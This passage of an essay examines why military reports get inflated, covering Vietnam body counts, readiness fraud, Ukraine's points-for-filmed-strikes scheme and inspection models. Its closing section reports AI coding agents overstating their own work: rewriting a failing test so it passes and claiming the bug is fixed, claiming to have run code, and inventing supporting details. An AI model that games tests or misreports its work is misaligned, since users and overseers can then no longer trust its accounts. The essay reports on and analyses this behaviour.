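| Kosovo, 1999 | Tanks destroyed from the air | Analysts with film; a survey team after the war | Honest error; inflation and suppression disputed | Ground survey and *Newsweek* |
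| Body count, Vietnam | Enemy dead | Hardly anyone once the unit had left | Error, inflation and falsification; low enemy strength figures | Officers' testimony, captured weapons, CIA analysis |
| My Lai and forbidden bombing | Enemy dead at My Lai; secrecy or "reaction" reports for the bombing | Airmen over My Lai; the few with accurate bombing records | Falsification and suppression | Letters to Congress and Senate testimony |
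| US compliance and readiness | Full compliance and high ratings | Inspectors and auditors | Falsification and inflation, some error | Discussions with officers, a secret recording, audits |
| Progress in Iraq and Afghanistan | Improvement within one tour | Other intelligence agencies and inspectors | Mainly selective or softened reporting | Complaints, audits and released interviews |
| Ghost soldiers | Pay for every name on the roll | Ministries and American paymasters | Falsification and inflation | Payday headcount, audits, missing defenders |
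| Russian readiness before 2022 | High percentages and good inspections | Inspectors and the General Staff | Probably inflation and staging | Captured documents and failure in battle |
| Kupiansk and Siversk | Towns taken and positions held | Drone crews, mapmakers and bloggers | Inflation and falsification | Public maps, bloggers and lost ground |

Most officers who could have checked a report in time served in the same chain of command as the people who made it, and many would have looked worse if they had found it false. The people who exposed false reports usually had less to lose. Butt worked for Churchill's scientific adviser, Ridenhour had left the Army, and DeepState's mapmakers don't need a general's approval.

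Nearly all the errors in these cases made the people reporting look better, but that alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since duplicate claims by honest gunners also inflate a total.

### The cost of a false number

A subordinate who inflates a figure gains credit but takes a risk, and economists have studied how he might weigh the two. Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989) analysed an arrangement that resembles insurance. One party has a guaranteed income and doesn't mind risk, while the other has an uncertain income and wants to avoid it. Both can see the uncertain income, but the person who receives it can, at a cost, falsify what they both see.

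A simpler version of the problem applies to the body count. Suppose a battalion commander gains *b* points of credit for each enemy death he reports and loses *cf*²/2 points for adding *f* false deaths. The loss rises with the square of *f* because a couple of extra bodies are easy to explain, whereas 50 may require an invented battle and several officers willing to vouch for it. His net gain from the false deaths is *bf* − *cf*²/2. One more false death gains him *b* points and loses him about *cf*, so he stops when the two are equal, at *f* = *b*/*c*.

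If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, he adds five. That gives him 50 points of credit at a cost of 25, a net gain of 25. Adding four or six would net him only 24. If his superiors double the reward, he adds ten. If they instead double the cost, perhaps by visiting more battlefields, he adds two or three.

The formula leaves out the true number of deaths, so under it a battalion that killed nobody would add as many false deaths as one that killed 40. This is unrealistic, since false deaths are easier to hide among real ones. But the formula does separate the reward for a high number from the deterrents to faking one, and a superior can change both. The deterrents include the officer's conscience and the chance that someone will catch him.

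If *c* were the same everywhere, a general could subtract five from every report and get the true count. But suppose one battalion fights near headquarters, where *c* is 5, and another fights in a remote forest, where *c* is 1. With *b* still at 10, the first adds two kills to its report and the second adds ten. The first kills 18 and reports 20, while the second kills 12 and reports 22. A general who subtracts the average inflation of six credits them with 14 and 16. His total of 30 is correct, but he ranks the second battalion above the first, which killed more.

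A superior who discounts every claim also treats honest officers badly. A commander who kills 15 and reports 15 gets credit for nine, which gives him a reason to start inflating too. Cutting claims to about a third, as Army staff in the Gulf War and Fukudome off Formosa did, has the same drawbacks.

Giving officers a third of the credit for each reported death, by contrast, would lower *b* and therefore reduce inflation, but it would also weaken the reward for real success. Lacker and Weinberg found a similar trade-off. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents falsification pays a flat amount when the outcome is low. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of outcome.

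In the battalion example, even a small reward produces some inflation, because the first false death brings the commander almost no shame or risk. If every false death brought him at least three points of shame or risk, he would have no reason to lie for a reward below three.

### Rewarding only what superiors can count

Officers can also neglect important work without reporting anything false. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. It begins with the argument over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some teachers may also cheat. The paper mentions one in South Carolina who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve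 her performance rating.

In their clearest result, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care. If she pays a bonus for speed, he shifts all his effort to speed, because care earns him nothing extra. She does best to pay only a fixed wage, even if he doesn't mind financial risk.

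Suppose a battalion willingly works ten hours a day, and its commander wants it both to protect villages and to hunt guerrillas. Let the value of its work be the hours spent protecting multiplied by the hours spent hunting. Five hours on each gives a value of 25. If he rewards only dead guerrillas, the battalion may work 12 hours instead of ten, but it spends them all hunting, so the value of its work falls to zero.

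Real units don't respond so completely, because many officers care about work that nobody counts. The result also depends on the tasks competing for time. If hunting guerrillas made it easier to protect villages, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would justify a stronger reward for hunting. American commanders in Vietnam often assumed something like this, but officials working with the villagers complained that the 9th Division's methods had undone years of their work.

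Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, adapted this kind of model to war. They assumed that soldiers will work hard anyway, and that a medal or the hope of promotion is enough to direct their effort. One type of military pursues victory whatever its leaders measure, and the other pursues the measure itself. To explain the difference, they borrowed a comparison from Steven Kerr's 1975 work on misplaced rewards. An American draftee in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while one in Vietnam went home after a year, whether or not his side was winning.

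Blanken and Lepore distinguish between the information a measure gives a commander and the incentive it gives his troops. In one example, troops should attack a weak enemy directly and a strong enemy indirectly. If they score one point for choosing correctly and none for choosing wrongly, they will always choose correctly. But the commander will then always see a score of one, so he can't tell whether the war is going very well against a weak enemy or only fairly well against a strong one. A different scoring system lets him work out the enemy's strength but rewards his troops for choosing the wrong attack every time.

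A commander can become too optimistic without receiving a single false report. Suppose troops accurately report 500 enemy dead, which represents ten units of progress if they are trying to win but only two if they are trying to raise the count. A commander who thinks both equally likely will estimate six units. If the troops are in fact trying to raise the count, he has overestimated progress threefold.

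This explains how even an accurate body count could mislead Washington, but not why officers invented bodies, a question Blanken and Lepore leave outside their model. They treat the Second World War as the easier case, since soldiers and leaders shared a goal and leaders could concentrate on gathering information. But the gunners over Lille presumably wanted to win as much as Roosevelt did, and their claims were still far off.

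Blanken and Lepore also predicted that leaders would overestimate progress in Afghanistan. Public statements did turn out too hopeful, but this only partly supports their model, which describes leaders who are themselves deceived. Rumsfeld, for example, had received two bleak assessments before he praised his speechwriters' cheerful statistics.

### Ten percent at each level

Reports can also become less accurate as they pass up the chain. The economist Gordon Tullock criticised the idea that a president ends up knowing more than anyone because each official passes up the most important information. As Mises Wire summarises his objection, this idea ignores whether each official has any incentive to pass on the best information. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) proposed that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that these distortions often accumulate instead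 of correcting themselves. Leaders may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

Suppose a patrol kills 100 enemy soldiers over several months, and each headquarters above it adds 10 percent. The company reports 110, the battalion 121, the brigade 133, the division 146, the corps 161 and the theatre headquarters 177. Although each addition is small, the final figure is 77 percent too high.

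Tullock was concerned with error more generally. Haeffele and Hobson, in *Inside Leviathan*, quote him as saying that it grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Random error distorts reports less than inflation does. If each level is equally likely to be 10 percent too high or too low, the final figure will typically be off by about 25 percent, but the average over many patrols will be about right. If every level inflates by 10 percent, the total for a thousand patrols will still be 77 percent too high.

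The cases offer only limited support for the idea that exaggeration grows steadily with each level of command. The Russian blogger who described "beautiful reports" said that each level exaggerates a little more, but he gave no figures. At My Lai, the figure of 69 deaths stayed the same as it passed up the chain, while the reported cause and place of the deaths changed. In Kosovo, Corley's staff accepted only 93 of the 181 strikes on tanks that pilots had reported, so an extra level can remove errors as well as add them. Off Formosa, Kuno's report went straight to Tokyo without first going through Fukudome, who would have cut it by two-thirds.

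Downs thought orders were distorted in the same way on their way down, as when training on preventing sexual assault was reduced to a single sentence over the radio.

### Reluctance to give bad news

People hesitate to give bad news even when no promotion depends on it. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

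Later experiments found the effect in quite different settings. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) describes an experiment with 165 pairs of women, in which one woman gave the other good or bad news. The women were reluctant to give bad news to both friends and strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, people returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important.

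The reasons are less clear. The women's behaviour was more consistent with a wish to make a good impression than with concern for the recipient's feelings. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, based on an experiment with 309 people, found more support for a private fear of distressing the recipient. Participants were equally reluctant whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. This seems to conflict with Wong and Gerras's view that distance makes it easier for officers to lie, but both can be true, because an email still goes to a particular person, while an officer who ticks a box may doubt that anyone will read it.

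Dibble and Levine (2010), in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, suggested that people may be eager to share good news as well as reluctant to share bad. Either way, good news reaches a headquarters sooner than bad.

None of these experiments tested soldiers reporting to a superior who writes their appraisals. The closest military evidence is the Army War College's 1970 survey and the Central Command investigation, in which many officers and analysts complained of distorted reporting in general. The experiments suggest that removing the threat to careers would help but that some reluctance would remain.

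### Character, incentives and impossible demands

The simplest explanation for false reports is that dishonest people write them, and character certainly mattered. Thompson complained about the killings at My Lai while other men who saw them kept quiet, and Lonnie Franks wrote to his senator about false strike reports his colleagues were filing. Temperament can also affect how people misreport. Downs divided self-interested officials into "climbers", who want more power and prestige, and "conservers", who want to keep what they have. A climber might inflate a body count, while a conserver might say nothing about a lost trench.

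False reporting appears too widespread for character to be the main cause. If it were, false reports should cluster around a few bad officers and stop when those officers leave. The inspector general found errors by nine of ten Marine squadron commanders, and officers at several Army posts described the same false forms. Schwarzkopf invented body counts to get his superiors off the radio, and it seems unlikely that most of his colleagues were more principled.

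Incentives better explain the direction of false reports. In Vietnam, MACV wanted high enemy losses and low enemy strength, and its figures overstated the first and understated the second. Kuzovlev received Russia's highest military honour for a city his troops didn't fully hold. Afghan commanders kept deserters on the rolls because each one brought in money. Yet many officers report bad news despite the incentives. For example, Army units admitted that the Chinook missed its readiness goal every year for a decade.

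Other officers lied because they couldn't do what their superiors demanded. American company commanders were required to complete more training than they had days for, and the Osprey squadron had to reach a readiness rate that the Marine Corps hadn't funded. In Ukraine, officers hid the loss of trenches because they feared an order to retake them. But impossible demands don't explain why Afghan commanders invented soldiers or why Henderson reported only 20 civilian deaths.

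An impossible demand doesn't always produce false reports. The Navy's destroyers in Japan were also short of training time, but their records were largely accurate. Their crews could admit to an expired certificate and still sail, whereas an Army captain who admitted to falling short looked like a failure. The two services differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that an impossible demand leads to false reports mainly when admitting failure would hurt the person reporting it. This explanation, too, therefore rests mainly on incentives, while character helps explain why some people refuse to misreport.

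Ethical fading, in which people stop noticing that signing a false form is lying, may explain why many officers do it calmly. It fits routine paperwork much better than it fits the cover-up at My Lai, where someone removed documents from the division's files.

### Democracies and dictatorships

Downs meant his theory to apply in both democracies and totalitarian states, and his examples of bureaucracies included the U.S. State Department and the Chinese Communist army. False reporting could be more common under a dictator, because officers may fear him more and journalists and legislators have less power to expose them.

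Dixit (2006) makes a related argument, though it is theoretical and concerns public services rather than armies. Officials know what a service costs to provide and their ruler doesn't, so he has to let them keep some extra money in return for the truth. A ruler who wants the money for himself is less willing to do this and tolerates worse services instead. By analogy, such a ruler might be less willing to reward an officer for admitting that his brigade is weak.

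The nine cases can't show which kind of government receives more false reports. Several come from the United States, largely because American auditors, courts and legislators have published so much evidence. Evidence about Russia comes more from captured documents, hostile governments and bloggers, and these sources cover only part of what Russian officers report. Some cases also go against expectations, since Russia published the poor results of its surprise inspection in 2013, and the American-led coalition in Afghanistan stopped publishing attack figures that same year.

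The cases differ more clearly in what people inside the system can do about a false report. Downs expected top officials of any large bureaucracy to fear thorough investigations by outsiders. Ridenhour could start such an investigation by writing to Congress, and the Army had to answer. Russian bloggers disputed the capture of Kupiansk almost at once, but Putin still gave out the medals.

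## Reporting systems that resist inflation

Armed forces can discourage false reports by raising the chance of catching a lie or by reducing what an officer gains from telling one. Most of the designs they have tried aim to catch more lies, because a general can order an inspection much faster than he can change how officers earn promotion.

### How many reports to check

Suppose a captain gains 5 points of credit by inflating a readiness report that nobody checks, but loses 50 points instead if an inspector checks it. When inspectors check a randomly chosen share *p* of all reports, the captain can expect to gain 5(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 5 − 55*p*, by inflating. This is zero when *p* is 1/11, so the captain does better by reporting honestly when inspectors check more than one report in 11.

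If superiors double the credit to 10, inspectors have to check more than one report in six. If superiors double the penalty to 100 instead, checking just over one in 21 is enough. A severe penalty can therefore replace some inspections, but only if the captain believes the colonel will impose it. The captain may doubt this, because a colonel may hesitate to ruin a captain's career over four broken trucks.

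Announcing in advance which reports will be checked defeats the purpose of checking, because a captain who knows that inspectors will look at his March report can tell the truth in March and inflate the other 11 months' reports at no risk.

Checks by friends fail because friends don't report every lie they find. If the captain's friend reports only one lie in five, he has to check more than five reports in 11 to deter the captain from lying. If he reports one lie in 20, the captain still gains by lying even when his friend checks every report, because only 5 percent of lies are exposed and deterring him takes at least a 9 percent chance of exposure. The friend also has a reason to be lenient if the captain will be inspecting the friend's company next month.

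The calculation assumes that the captain cares only about these points and that inspectors can tell a lie from a mistake. Many officers wouldn't lie for 5 points or 50. Inspectors who punish mistakes as lies will also frighten honest officers.

### Surprise inspections

In October 1948, General Curtis LeMay took over the US Strategic Air Command, which flew America's nuclear bombers. Its crews had earned good bombing scores by flying lower than they would in a war and aiming at reflectors that showed up clearly on radar. In January 1949, LeMay ordered the whole command to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from a realistic height. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. The easy tests had inflated the earlier scores without anyone needing to falsify them.

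The command later relied on unannounced inspections. A team would land at a base and order the bomber wing there to start its war plan, so the inspectors watched the aircraft take off instead of reading reports on their condition. Bombing improved greatly during the 1950s, but crews also got better aircraft and much more practice, so the inspections don't account for all of the improvement.

Surprise inspections lose much of their value once commanders learn what to keep ready, as may have happened in Russia after 2013.

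### Mock battles and training standards

At the National Training Center, which the US Army opened in the California desert in the early 1980s, visiting units fight a resident force that knows the ground and plays the enemy month after month. Lasers on the weapons and sensors on the soldiers and vehicles record most hits, and observers follow the visiting units. Afterwards, the observers review the battle with the unit's officers. The recording makes it hard for a captain to claim he took a hill if his tanks were knocked out at the bottom of it.

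Visiting units often lost, particularly in the early years. RAND researchers who studied the centre's records found that attacks seldom succeeded without good reconnaissance, a pattern that the units' own training reports could not have shown so clearly.

Units know months in advance that they are going, but this does less harm than announcing an ordinary inspection, because the best way to prepare for a free-thinking opponent is to train for battle, which the Army wants them to do. The visit still shows a unit at its best, and the unit's skills may have faded a year later.

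Organisers can spoil a mock battle by controlling the opponent. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. They had some reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to test other things, but the command that ran the exercise later conceded in its own report that the ending was scripted.

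Mock battles on this scale are too expensive for every company. From 2016, the US Army tried to make ordinary training ratings harder to inflate by replacing much of the commander's judgement with published standards. To rate itself fully trained in a task such as an attack, a unit generally had to perform it at night, with most of its leaders and soldiers present and an evaluator from outside the unit watching. The evaluator marked each step as done or not done. A captain who felt confident in a company could no longer give it the top rating if it had attacked only once, in daylight, with half its soldiers on leave.

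These standards make a false rating easier to disprove, but there is little public evidence on whether ratings became more honest. The evaluator came from outside the company but often from the same brigade, so two captains could grade each other. Night exercises with evaluators also take time, which company commanders were already short of.

### Inspectors from outside the chain

In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon testing office that reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, because the armed services had been testing their own weapons and had a strong incentive to pass them. In 2000 this office reported that the Osprey was seldom fully ready.

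Outside investigators can act quickly once they start looking. In August 2026, Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation charged a deputy battalion commander in the Odesa region with issuing fictitious combat orders that produced $15,600 in combat pay. The charge came five days after the checks began, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine starts checks*. If convicted, the deputy commander faces up to 12 years in prison, a penalty far larger than the gain.

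Outside inspectors usually know less about a unit than its own officers do, and may rely on those officers' records. They also need someone powerful to protect them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to about half its size, arguing that it duplicated other work.

### The directed telescope

A commander can also send his own observers forward. The military historian Martin van Creveld called this a "directed telescope" in *Command in War* (1985), because the commander can point it at whatever part of his army he wants to see. Napoleon sent trusted officers to look at particular units and report directly to him. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery did much the same in 1944 and 1945 with a small team of young liaison officers, who drove to forward headquarters during the day and reported to him in the evening.

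An observer of this kind has no command of his own to protect, and he reports directly to the commander instead of through four headquarters. The evidence that using such observers works comes mostly from the memoirs and biographies of successful generals, who are unlikely to dwell on the times their observers misled them.

The most famous failure, if it was one, came in September 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had little idea what his armies were doing near the Marne in France, so he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch to visit them. Hentsch found the Second Army about to retreat and told the First Army to retreat too, although its commanders thought they were winning. His instructions from Moltke were oral, and historians still disagree about how much authority he had. An observer who can also give orders does more than check reports, and the outcome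 may depend on his mood and judgement.

Subordinates may see such observers as spies. The Marine Corps' manual on command warns that careless use of directed telescopes can damage the trust between a commander and his subordinates. Montgomery's officers probably caused less resentment because everyone knew who they were and expected their visits.

### Ukraine's points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones: Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, gives military units points for hitting Russian targets only if they can prove the hits on video. Units exchange the points for equipment. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) dates the pilot version to August 2024 and describes a crew that needed two recordings for each claim, one from the attack drone as it closed in and another from a second drone showing the result. The unit uploads both recordings to Delta, the army's software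 for tracking the battlefield.

Analysts in Kyiv then review the footage. They classify thousands of strikes a day as "hit" or "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The unit spends its points in Brave1 Market, a government online shop, and the state pays the manufacturer. Mölling notes in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that soldiers receive no prize money.

In principle, this is a much stronger check than inspecting one report in 11, because someone outside the brigade reviews every claim before the brigade gets anything for it. But the officials who run the scheme also quote its totals as proof of its success, so they don't gain from finding that the totals are too high.

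A false claim can earn a unit valuable equipment. In November 2026, Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* reported that National Guard units had accumulated over 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 a point. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* lists 12 points for a casualty and 40 for a destroyed tank. At that rate, a unit would receive nearly $1,400 of equipment for a casualty and about $4,600 for a tank.

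The government changes the point values to steer the drone crews. According to Shevko, killing an infantryman at first earned only 3 points, and some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. After arguments between senior commanders, the value rose to 6 and then 12. The BBC gives slightly different figures, with the value rising from 2 to 6. Capturing a Russian soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange a prisoner for one of its own. Mykhailo Fedorov, who introduced the scheme as digital minister and later became defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes."

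Drone units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, according to The Independent. The higher values, the growing number of units taking part and Russia's use of more small groups on foot may all have contributed. Some of the rise could also come from crews filming kills they would not have recorded before.

The scheme is now a large part of how Ukraine supplies its drone units. In 2025 it recorded 819,737 filmed hits, almost 240,000 of them on personnel, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026). By September 2026, more than 400 units had used it and ordered over 750,000 items, according to UNN's *Payments under the ePoints program are delayed*. Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (2026) reported that orders had passed $2 billion by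 November.

### Whether anyone has audited the kills

The best public check of the scheme's accuracy covers one brigade in December 2024. That month, the brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most famous drone units, and neighbouring units that knew the area complained. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated and reported in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had fought very well but that its records contained several errors. The brigade had recorded one soldier's death more than once, listed two groups of four soldiers as killed although the video showed otherwise, and listed an armoured vehicle as destroyed although nothing had hit it.

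These claims had passed the review in Kyiv. Butusov blamed a dispute over who controlled drone distribution, which had left it unclear whom the reviewers answered to. He did not say whether the brigade had lied or been careless. He had proposed such a rating himself, so he is not a neutral judge of the scheme.

After a reassessment, the brigade lost 300 points, equal to fewer than eight destroyed tanks. Butusov mentions no other penalty, though he warns that future scandals could damage careers. If a unit loses only the false points when caught, the audit calculation has a gain of 5 and no further penalty, so the unit benefits from lying unless reviewers catch every false claim.

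A more promising change was to open each unit's strike reports to neighbouring units. They know the area, and because they compete for the same drones, they have good reason to check the reports closely. They also have a reason to dispute honest claims, and Butusov conceded that open reports would increase competition for targets.

State auditors have looked mainly at purchasing. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Інформаційне повідомлення про виконання рішення Рахункової палати від 06.03.2026 № 8-1* (2026) says that more than half of the state's drone contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers broke procurement law, but its detailed conclusions are secret. The Chamber announced in August 2026 that its second audit, *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025*, also covered purchasing. Neither audit was designed to check whether the strikes happened. An auditor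 could check by randomly selecting a thousand accepted claims and giving the footage to a second team that doesn't know what the first one decided.

Even a careful second team would see cases it couldn't settle from film. A man lying still in a field may be dead, wounded or pretending, and the judgment affects the score. A kill earns 12 points and a wounding 8, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. Reviewers also need to be ready for altered footage, like the Russian flag videos. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reported that Fedorov promised better video verification in April 2026.

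### Shared kills and unfilmed work

Artillery, mortars and several drones may all hit the same vehicle, and the people running the scheme have to decide who gets the points. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. Some also attacked vehicles that were already disabled, which wastes a drone but can still produce genuine footage.

Shevko heard that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, presumably to save the targets for themselves. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commanded a drone regiment, blamed a minority of selfish commanders. He said that when his unit and another destroyed three vehicles together, each commander insisted that the other take credit for a disputed vehicle.

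Honest crews can also go unpaid because they lack video. An attack drone's camera may fail just before impact, or the second drone may be busy directing artillery. A soldier in another regiment told Shevko that his crews flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where they couldn't confirm their strikes, so "those missions don't count". The two-video rule excludes some true claims as well as false ones, and it probably excludes more true ones far from the front.

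Early in 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had led a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, argued that points for infantry had drawn drones away from Russian supply lines and drone crews 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the corps commanders his units served all asked for strikes on infantry. His crews were hitting targets only 1.44 kilometres away on average, and he said he would need three times as many crews to change that. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* also quotes Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer in O'Leary's old brigade, who largely agreed with O'Leary but said that Russian jamming now stopped many drones from reaching that far. So the points may have encouraged crews to strike nearby infantry when commanders and jamming were already forcing them to do so.

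The government has tried to fill the gaps by awarding points for more kinds of work. Reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuation by robot now earn points, and hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) reported plans to award more points for distant targets. Each addition needs its own form of proof and its own point value. Karpiuk complained in 2025 that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth 3.2 points as a target, while an infantryman was worth 12. By May 2026 the operator was worth twice as many points as the infantryman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*.

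A unit in a quiet sector still has fewer chances to score. Mölling notes that few points don't mean poor work, and that outsiders can't tell how much the state adjusts for such differences. In June 2026, the ministry announced a trial of guaranteed monthly deliveries based on a unit's tasks and the intensity of fighting. Units that can count on enough drones also have less reason to inflate their claims.

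### Lowering the gain from lying

If the captain in the audit calculation loses 10 points for honestly reporting that his trucks don't work, lying saves him those 10 points and gains him another 5. To deter him, inspectors then have to check more than three reports in 11, instead of more than one in 11. An army that stops punishing bad news could get the same honesty with about a third of the inspections.

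A military that wants more honest reports could start by imposing fewer requirements. Wong and Gerras recommended this, and in 2018 the US Army dropped several, including an online risk assessment that soldiers had to complete before taking trips in their own cars. But the list tends to grow again, because each requirement has a sponsor who thinks it matters and a scandal that seems to justify it.

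Another approach is to protect people who report their own failures. After an aircraft crash, the American armed forces run a safety investigation in which investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate investigation handles blame. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt can then say so before the same mistake brings down another aircraft. The drawback is that families and courts may never see what he said. Few people would want the same protection to cover a massacre.

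Militaries can also keep a measure out of promotion decisions. In 2014, the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly tests or known about the cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100. The Air Force then began recording only whether officers passed or failed.

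Ukraine's defence ministry faced the same problem when it announced a digital "combat effectiveness rating" of commanders based on reported strikes. Bohdan Krotevych, then chief of staff of the Azov brigade, objected in dev.ua's *If commanders only think about ratings, then we're all screwed*. The deputy minister responsible apologised for the term and invited officers to discuss it, according to dev.ua's *Deputy Minister of Defense Kateryna Chernogorenko said that the term "efficiency rating*.

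The objection to this approach is that without figures, promotion boards will rely more on superiors' opinions, which can reward charm and loyalty. It is also hard for a general to disregard a score he has seen. The National Training Center was meant for learning, but many officers believed a bad fortnight there could hurt their careers.

### What checking costs

Every inspection takes time away from the work it measures. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force replaced its large scheduled inspections with smaller, more continuous ones, partly because wings were spending months preparing for inspections instead of for war. Collecting proof can also endanger people, as one of the generals Kinnard surveyed said of the body count. While a Ukrainian drone hovers to film a wreck, it can't protect anyone elsewhere.

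The damage to trust is harder to measure. Armies want captains to act without waiting for permission, but a captain who expects constant inspection may do only what he can document. He may also stop telling his colonel about small problems if the colonel's first response is to send someone to check. Selecting officers for inspection at random helps, because those selected have no reason to think anyone suspects them.

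## AI agents that report success they did not achieve

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task with little supervision. A coding agent, for example, reads a company's software, changes it, runs tests and writes its user a short account of what it did. A user who gives an agent a day's work and reads only this account depends on it much as a captain depends on his sergeant's account of the ford. But agents leave detailed records, so researchers can measure how often their accounts are wrong, which they can't do from the known military cases.

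### How training can reward a false claim

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Tasks for coding agents usually come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Developers take a public software project, return it to its state before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. They score the agent's work with hidden tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

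Passing these tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing the intended task. Training reinforces reward hacking just as it would a real fix, because both earn the same score.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) warns that a grader that credits a claim of success in an agent's closing message without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. The paper cites a model trained to predict what a computer would display in response to an agent's commands. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions more accurate.

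Suppose a grader gives one point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one, and catches three out of four false claims. An agent that can't do the task scores zero if it admits this and 0.25 on average if it claims success. Even if the grader caught 99 in 100 false claims, claiming success would still score slightly higher on average, because a caught claim loses no points. At the three-in-four catch rate, admitting failure scores better only if the grader deducts more than a third of a point for each false claim it catches, or gives more than 0.25 points for the admission. The same calculation applied to the captain's readiness report.

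The training system in *FrogNano* (2026) flags an agent that says its tests passed when the record contains no passing run. The system logs the false claim but doesn't count it towards a verdict of reward hacking, so the claim isn't penalised as a hack.

### Changing the test instead of the software

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its software charges $5 for delivery on an order of exactly $50. A programmer has written a test that places a $50 order and checks that delivery is free. The test fails, and the shop's owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

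The correct fix is to change "more than 50" to "50 or more" in the software. Instead, the agent changes the test to require a $5 charge. It runs all the tests, which now pass, and reports, "I fixed the delivery bug. All tests pass." The second sentence is true, but customers with $50 orders will still pay for delivery.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", where the oracle is whatever determines the right answer. In training, a grader can catch it by running its own copy of the original test. The shop's owner may have no other copy in use, so he would have to check which files the agent changed.

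The dishonest part of the example is the claim that the bug is gone. Changing a test is sometimes right. If the shop had raised its threshold to $60 and nobody had updated the test, the agent should have edited it and told the owner.

### False claims in everyday work

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When questioned, the model tended to defend the claim with invented details, such as a laptop it said it had used. That September, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba acknowledged that ChatGPT might claim to have done a great job on a website when it hadn't, and called such deceptions "petty", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025).

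Yang and colleagues have since measured how common false claims are in real programming work. They sampled 435 reports from sessions between programmers and coding agents, and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more. Some of these claims were minor, such as one agent's claim that it had built a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more.

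The team also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69 percent of them overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the server, though healthy, was still running the old version. The tests and the health check were real, which made the false claims more convincing.

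Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three messages and under six minutes.

The 37 percent figure can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the programmers worked on public projects and had chosen to publish their logs. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that lacked enough support in the record, some of which may have been true.

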